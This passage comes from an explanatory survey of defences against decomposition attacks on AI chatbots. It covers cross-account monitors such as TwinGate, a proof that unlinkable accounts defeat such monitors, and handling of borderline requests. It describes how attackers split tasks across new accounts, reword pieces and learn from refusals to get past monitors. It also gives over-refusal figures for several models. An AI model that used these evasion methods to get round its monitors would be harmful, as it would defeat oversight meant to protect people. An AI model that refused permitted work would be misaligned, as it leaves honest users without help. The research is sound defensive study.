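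One test used split tasks from the DecomposedHarm study, with the requests reworded to make them harder to match. On average, one model's ten closest results included 64.9% of the other pieces of the same task. The best general-purpose search model found 58.8%, although it has more than 25 times as many parameters.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the guard, the system caught 49.5% of the harmful cases when it retrieved one related request and 76.5% when it retrieved five. Precision fell only from 92.9% to 91.2%. If half the cases were harmful, the guard wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones with five related requests. A larger guard, Qwen3-14B, had higher precision but caught only 58.5% of the harmful cases.

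A realistic history contains many unrelated requests, so Liao and colleagues also mixed the pieces into 50,000 real user queries. The closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five lookalike requests from other tasks for each search. Harmful tasks were harder to match than harmless ones. With the lookalikes and 24 extra tasks in the history, none of the five search models found the right task for more than 62.2% of harmful searches. A service with millions of users would have far more lookalikes.

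Such errors can harm people who have done nothing unusual. If three strangers have each asked about a suspect, a fourth reader's question may appear to complete an attack. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and present their method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

### TwinGate

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, also search everyone's requests, but their system blocks requests without a language model to judge them and uses no information about who sent them. TwinGate turns each request into two lists of numbers. A fixed encoder represents what the text means, and a trained encoder represents the goal it might serve. The system then follows these steps:

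1. If the meaning almost exactly matches an earlier request, copy the decision on that request.
2. Otherwise, block the request if its goal is close enough to that of any earlier request.
3. Otherwise, allow it.
4. Store both lists and the decision.

The earlier request in step 2 need not have looked suspicious. The visitor's question about the cook passes because nothing related is in the store. His question about the doctor can then fail because the question about the cook is now there. To avoid blocking ordinary readers, the trained encoder must place requests close together only if they belong to a harmful task.

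Its training objective reflects this. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the representations of requests $i$ and $j$. For each piece $i$ of a harmful task, the training takes every other piece $p$ of the same task in the batch and minimises the average of

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne i} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

The sum covers all the other requests in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the training focuses on the closest ones. Training pulls pieces of the same harmful task together through the numerator and pushes everything else away through the denominator. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so the training never pulls two of them together. When the researchers treated harmless tasks the same way as harmful ones, performance dropped sharply.

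The dataset has 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 harmless ones. On tasks absent from training, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests.

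TwinGate also reduced attack success from about 99% to 9% against an automated attacker that revised its questions after each failure. This was partly because every failed attempt went into the store and made the next one easier to recognise. Rewording each piece raised attack success to 16%. An attacker who had the encoder's weights and optimised the text against them reached 18%.

Storage is a harder problem. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor holds about 6 million requests, so a service receiving 1,000 a second would fill it in 100 minutes. Sun, Li and colleagues merge similar old requests to save space, and TwinGate kept most of its accuracy with a store a quarter the size of the traffic. Even with a store that small relative to traffic, covering a month of the service's requests would take more than 100 such processors, and an attacker can start again once earlier requests are no longer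 stored.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a related monitor for AI agents. It groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive, and a second monitor judges each group.

### When nothing connects the accounts

All these methods use a shared account, topic or apparent goal to infer that requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such inferences can't always identify who combines the answers.

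Suppose the library's chatbot receives four questions about alibis from four accounts. The visitor may control all four accounts, or they may belong to four readers who don't share the answers. If the requests, their timing and the account records are identical in both cases, a rule that uses only this information must make the same decisions. If it allows all four questions, a visitor who controls the accounts learns who the thief is. If it blocks the question about the niece, it stops the visitor in the first case but wrongly refuses an innocent reader in the second.

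A better classifier can't remove this problem, because the service doesn't know what happens to the answers after they leave it. Checking draft answers before sending them doesn't help either, because the chatbot would draft the same answers in both cases.

The proof also shows how many legitimate users must be wrongly blocked to stop an attacker who has one try and whose requests look just like legitimate ones. Suppose that, besides the visitor, 10 readers ask about the cook, 20 about the doctor, 5 about the niece and 8 about the chauffeur. The visitor needs all four answers, so the library can stop him by blocking every question about the niece. This wrongly blocks five readers, the fewest possible. If the library will accept only one wrongly blocked reader on average, it can block those questions one time in five, and the visitor succeeds the other 80% of the time.

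In general, let $B$ be the expected number of legitimate requests that the service blocks. Let $D$ be the number it would have to block to stop every task, choosing the cheapest necessary piece of each. The lowest possible attack success rate is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

### The test on 91 tasks

To apply this to realistic requests, Sun, Zhao and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that require 365 pieces of code in total. They also wrote 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. Automated tests confirmed that the answers to the legitimate requests did the same job as those an attacker would need.

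Stopping all 91 tasks would require blocking 1,998 of the matched requests, or 17.5%. If the service may block no more than 1%, the formula gives an attack success rate of at least 94.3%, even against a defender that recognises every piece perfectly.

The researchers then tested practical monitors that could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows results in per cent for 11 families of tasks that were new to the monitors, with one attempt per piece.

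| Monitor | Attack success | Matched legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering across accounts | 100 | 0 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, one request at a time | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Language model with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Language model with a running summary | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Perfect record of pieces, pooled over all users | 0 | 25.5 |

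Every monitor that stayed within both caps let through at least 99% of attacks. When attackers could try each piece twice, all attacks succeeded in the test with the most legitimate requests. The monitors that stopped more attacks also refused more of the matched requests, though each blocked less than 0.1% of unrelated traffic.

The perfect record works like an error-free Magnet inventory. When pooled over all users, it stopped every attack but refused a quarter of the matched requests. With a separate record for each account, it refused none of the matched requests, but an attacker who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

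The practical monitors could probably be better than these scores suggest, because the experiments had flaws, though none that affect the proof. The language-model judges had only 2 billion parameters and read at most 400 characters of each request. The matched requests all began with the same long introduction, so the judges often never reached the part that asked for code. TwinGate's encoder read only the first 64 tokens of requests that often ran to more than 1,000. It still blocked nothing after the researchers fixed this, but its original tests used much shorter questions.

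Splitting a task is also more effective when many other people make legitimate requests for the same pieces. With only one matched legitimate request for each attack request, the monitor with a running summary held attack success to 39.8% within the caps, though this rose to 84.2% with five attempts.

### Familiar users and repeated attempts

A service can do much better if its legitimate users form groups that it recognises. Suppose all the honest questions about the niece come from one book club with a long-standing account, while the visitor always uses new accounts. The chatbot can block the first question about the niece from any account it doesn't recognise, which stops the visitor and wrongly blocks the book club only once.

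With groups like this, the ideal defender could stop all 91 tasks by refusing one matched request per task, or 0.8% of the total. If every legitimate request came from a new account, the defender would again have to refuse 17.5%. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes. At a 1% refusal rate, the attack success rate was above 80% in half of them.

The advantage disappears when the attacker can try again. To keep the visitor from learning about the niece, the chatbot must block him every time he asks, but it must then also block legitimate newcomers every time they ask again. Let $\beta$ be the share of legitimate requests that the service may refuse, $d$ the share it would have to refuse to stop every task with one attempt each, and $r$ the number of attempts. The lowest possible attack success rate becomes

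$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[\,r-(r-1)\beta\,]}\right).$$

With $d = 0.8\%$ and a 1% cap, the ideal defender stops every attack if each piece can be attempted only once. Attack success rises to 37% with two attempts per piece and 92% with 16. This formula counts each refusal of the same newcomer separately. If the operator instead counts a newcomer once, and only when every attempt fails, the number of attempts no longer affects the trade-off.

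Attackers can also learn from refusals. In simulations, an attacker who used only one style of request and account had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker who tried several styles and shifted towards those that succeeded reached 99.4%. The service learns much less from refusals, because it can't tell whether each one stopped an attacker or a legitimate user.

### Connecting accounts and controlling use

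The limit applies to defenders who have only the requests and account records, so a useful remedy must give them more information or restrict what people can do. In the same tests, a hypothetical monitor that had data showing who combined the answers stopped every attack without refusing any legitimate request. Real services could get some of this information by linking accounts through payment cards, devices or internet addresses, though determined attackers can obtain several of each.

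A service can also make new accounts expensive. In the tests on unfamiliar task families, an attack with no defence in place needed an average of 3.45 requests, each from a new account. If an account cost $10, the attacker would pay about $35, which is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious goal, while the $10 fee would deter many honest users. Limiting the number of attempts per new account would help more if opening another account were expensive.

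An operator who controls what people can do with an answer doesn't have to identify the attacker. For example, the operator can run generated code only in an isolated environment, or reserve some tools for users with permission for a particular job. The library could discuss the later chapters only with members who have borrowed the novel. These controls are harder to apply to plain information, because a user can copy it down.

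Pooling histories also reduces privacy. The buffer keeps up to 30 of each person's most alarming requests, which may include innocent questions about illness, crime or sex. The search by Liao and colleagues requires the text of past requests from every user. TwinGate stores numerical representations without names, but for all traffic. Magnet can keep just a list of components, though a language model has to process every session to produce it.

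Linking accounts would go further by removing the separation that some people rely on for good reasons, such as keeping medical questions apart from work. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which could let a service limit each person to one account without learning who they are. Operators must also decide how long to keep the records. Deleting them after 30 days protects honest users, but it also lets the visitor avoid detection by asking about one suspect every 31 days.

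## Borderline requests: refuse, rewrite or ask

Correctly identifying the underlying request may not be enough to determine whether a guard should block it. Suppose someone writes, "My mother died last month and I'm her executor. How do I get into her email account?" The first sentence of that message could be a grieving relative's real reason for asking or an intruder's pretext, and a classifier that reads only the text has to treat both people alike.

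Removing the context doesn't solve the problem, as three mild examples show.

| Request | Without its context | Honest sender | Dishonest sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| My mother died and I'm her executor. How do I get into her email account? | How do I get into someone else's email account? | A relative | An intruder |
| Find vulnerabilities in my code. | Find vulnerabilities in this code. | A developer fixing a program | Someone planning to attack the program |
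| For my marketing course, how do fan accounts imitate a celebrity's style? | How do I imitate a celebrity online? | A student | A fraudster |

The code request comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which notes that such a request could lead to a repair or an attack. The marketing example is adapted from *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026). In the email and marketing examples, the shorter version sounds more harmful, which is misleading if the sender is honest. In the code example, the only context is the word "my", which anyone can type.

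Bayes' rule shows how much a claimed purpose $c$ should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid c)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{P(c\mid\text{harmful})}{P(c\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

Suppose that one in 100 people who ask how to get into another person's email is an intruder. If 30% of the honest people say they are an executor and only 3% of the intruders do, the claim lowers the chance that the person is an intruder from 1% to about 0.1%. If every intruder learns to make the claim, it instead raises the chance to about 3.3%. An easily copied claim is therefore useful evidence of honesty only until attackers start copying it.

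The examples also differ in whether honest and dishonest users need the same answer. The executor needs the email provider's procedure for relatives, which is of little use to an intruder without the right documents. The developer and the attacker need the same list of flaws. A system has much better options when the needs differ, because it can help the honest user while giving little help to the dishonest one.

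### Refusing

A system that refuses every borderline request will also block honest users. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The tenfold figure doesn't show how much of the extra blocking stopped attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

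SRD-GUARD leaves requests in its middle range of scores to the target model, which then faces the same choice.

### Rewriting the request

A system can also replace a risky request with a safer one. The guard in *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites requests to remove harm, unlike SRD-GUARD, which rewrites them to expose it. The guard reasons about what the user may want and labels the request completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful or completely harmful. It rejects completely harmful requests and rewrites borderline harmful ones before the target model answers them.

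The executor's question might become "What can relatives do with the email account of someone who has died?", which would serve the executor well. But "Find vulnerabilities in my code" might become "How do developers check code for vulnerabilities?", and the developer would learn nothing about her own program from the answer.

Training had two stages. For the supervised stage, the researchers gathered queries from seven public datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left about 163,000. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning, label and rewrite for each one. The researchers checked its labels against the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard and corrected the remaining inconsistencies. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to produce the same kind of output.

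The second stage used reinforcement learning on 24,000 selected examples. About 10,000 were cases where the model had written an unsafe rewrite or missed a completely harmful request. The other 14,000 were harmless queries, ordered from easy to hard. The researchers left out the hardest, because they led the model to copy the original query instead of improving it. The total reward was the sum of five parts:

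- The format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure.
- The label reward was 1 for the right label and 0.5 for certain near misses.
- The safety reward was 1 if WildGuard judged the rewrite safe, or if the model left a completely harmful request unmodified.
- The usefulness reward came from a separate model that scored the answer to the rewrite.
- The length reward favoured short rewrites and answers.

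Write $x$ for the original request, $x'$ for the rewrite, $y'$ for the answer to the rewrite, and $q$ for the usefulness score. For harmless requests the usefulness reward was $q(x, y')$, so the answer still had to suit the original question. For borderline harmful requests it was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q(x, y') + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(x', y').$$

Half of this reward depends on how well the answer suits the rewritten question, even if the user wanted something else. The reward has to allow some departure from what the user wanted, because an answer that fully suited the original question might be harmful.

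Across six benchmarks, the largest version had an attack success rate of 1.2% and an over-refusal rate of 0.0%. WildGuard's rates were 5.6% and 20.4%. In a separate test of five jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, the mean attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 40% to 0.8%, compared with 5.6% for WildGuard. The supervised stage accounted for nearly all the resistance to jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the labels and the rewrites.

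The over-refusal rate of zero is less impressive than it looks because Shen and colleagues counted an error only when the guard rejected a harmless request outright. They did not count cases where it labelled a harmless request borderline harmful and turned it into a different question. WildGuard judged the safety of rewrites in both training and testing, and four of the six benchmarks come from the same collections as the training data. The jailbreaks were prepared in advance, so none adapted to the guard.

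Rewriting ordinary queries brought little clear benefit. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on a general benchmark from 36.1% to 41.3%, but when corrected for answer length, the rate fell slightly, from 36.9% to 36.5%.

If a rewrite changes an honest user's question, the user gets an answer to something they didn't ask, and may not notice unless the system shows them the new version. If the rewrite keeps the harmful part of a request, the answer could still hurt people.

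### Letting users explain themselves

When a request's purpose is unclear, a system can ask the user what the answer is for. Zheng and colleagues used a benchmark called CarryOnBench to measure how much explanations help. They paired each of 398 harmful-sounding requests with a harmless purpose. A language model then played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 models, following a set plan for each message. In some conversations the user explained the purpose, while in others the user only objected, rephrased the request or made remarks such as "I see".

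For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They measured usefulness as the share of this list that the model covered at any point in the conversation. The table gives the percentages for six models. The last two columns show how often at least one answer scored 4 or 5 on a five-point harmfulness scale.

| Model | Useful: first answer | Useful: purpose stated at the start | Useful: after explanations | Useful: no explanations | Harmful: first answer | Harmful: after explanations |
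|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 | 24.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 9.4 | 65.0 |

Stating the purpose at the start roughly doubled the usefulness of these models' first answers, so they had withheld information that they could give. Explaining the purpose later worked about as well or better for 13 of the 14 models, but those conversations contained four answers on average and so had more chances to cover the list. Conversations without explanations are a fairer comparison, and they recovered much less.

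Explanations also came with more harmful answers, though the increase varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more useful with only a small increase in harmful answers, while Qwen3-Next-80B gave at least one harmful answer in almost two-thirds of conversations. Part of the increase comes from counting the worst of several answers. GPT-5.4's mean harmfulness score rose from 1.4 to 2.7 with explanations and to 2.1 without them.

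Refusing at first gave no lasting protection. Conversations with explanations ended with similar harmfulness scores, between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model first refused flatly or gave a useful answer.

Attackers can explain themselves too, but CarryOnBench doesn't test this because every simulated user is harmless by design. A model that receives the same messages from an attacker will still give the same answers, so the harmful answers in the table are a rough guide to what an attacker could get by copying the explanations. This wouldn't take much skill. Each additional explanatory message raised usefulness by about 10 percentage points, whereas arguing with the refusal lowered it.

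The users in the benchmark also volunteered their explanations, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models choose questions to ask. A question such as "Why do you want this?" mostly gives users a chance to make up a reason. "Which provider was the account with?" is more useful because the executor needs the answer to find the right procedure. Asking makes honest users send an extra message, but other people can be harmed if the system believes a lie.

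### Answering several interpretations

A system could answer more than one reading of a request instead of asking the user which one they meant. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to state each interpretation and answer it, usually with no more than five in one reply. They didn't build it as a safety defence, and they tested it on questions about short passages and requests to search databases. One example is a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers.

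For an ambiguous question, the training reward is the share of valid answers that the model finds. For a clear question, it is the share of the model's answers that are right, which discourages unnecessary alternatives. A model with 4 billion parameters found every valid answer for 61.0% of the ambiguous passage questions and 74.1% of the ambiguous database requests. It still offered many unnecessary alternatives, and on clear passage questions only 40.7% of its answers matched the correct one.

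Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, offering extra interpretations is better than silently choosing a wrong one. This is reasonable when the danger is misunderstanding the user, but a system that answers every interpretation would also give an attacker the answer they want.

A version designed for safety would have to leave out the harmful readings. For the email question, it could explain how relatives contact the provider and how people reset their own passwords, but not how to break into an account. This wouldn't work for the code question, because the harmless and harmful readings have the same answer, a list of the code's flaws. Reading extra answers takes the user a little time, but answering a harmful reading by mistake could hurt other people.

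### Giving the safe part of an answer

OpenAI's safe completions don't require the system to choose an interpretation of the request. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer harmless requests directly, give high-level guidance on restricted ones, and refuse those they can't safely answer even in part. A refusal should include a short reason and a safer alternative.

In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

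$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A detailed but seriously unsafe answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets a reward of 0.1, while a safe partial answer with $h = 0.6$ gets 0.6. The model therefore gets more reward by giving as much help as the policy allows. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers.

The best evidence comes from two models that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and more helpful. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of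 the time, the other model more helpful 30% of the time, and the two equally helpful the rest of the time.

GPT-5 Thinking, the released model trained with safe completions, also made less serious mistakes than o3. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not account for the whole difference. In the controlled comparison, however, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. None of these tests used an attacker who collects several partial answers and combines them.

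OpenAI used safe completions in all its GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The model can also apply a stricter refusal boundary to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, so the same request may get different answers depending on who asks.

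*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is more cautious than giving part of the answer, but less helpful to an honest user who needs the safe part.

Partial answers work well for the executor and the marketing student but frustrate professionals who need details. Those professionals are the users most affected when the policy is too strict. If the policy allows too much, it puts other people at risk.

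### Checking who is asking

Some work requires the dangerous details. Testers hired to break into a company's own network, for example, can't do their job with a partial answer. In such cases, operators can look for evidence outside the conversation, such as a business registration, professional certificates and a record of past work. These are harder for an attacker to produce than a copied sentence about being a security tester.

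Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access, as updated in October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malware. Organisations and individuals can apply, and individuals need government identification.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on computer systems. Only organisations can apply, and they must show evidence of their security work.
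- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government.

Every level still prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic normally requires data retention so it can monitor for misuse. Everyday code review doesn't need verification, and Anthropic says all users can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The developer in the earlier example should therefore get help without proving who she is.

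Honest applicants who can't supply the right evidence are wrongly turned down. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could compel it to hand over access, so a capable tester may be rejected for reasons unrelated to her intentions. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand was delaying Red Team decisions. Even after approval, the safeguards may block permitted work.

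OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cybersecurity guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Daybreak Red. Removing the guardrails barely changed the result because the model itself still refused the requests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer GPT-6 Cyber model.

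These rates show that the highest level of access removes refusals, but they don't measure how many honest applicants OpenAI rejects or how many approved users do harm. Someone can also steal a verified account, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. If an approved organisation breaks the rules of the trusted-access programme and a third party claims damages, OpenAI's terms generally make the organisation pay.

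OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* documentation says the company wants very few users to need trusted access and plans to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. Many honest users would then not have to apply for access, but a check based only on the request can't establish who owns the code.
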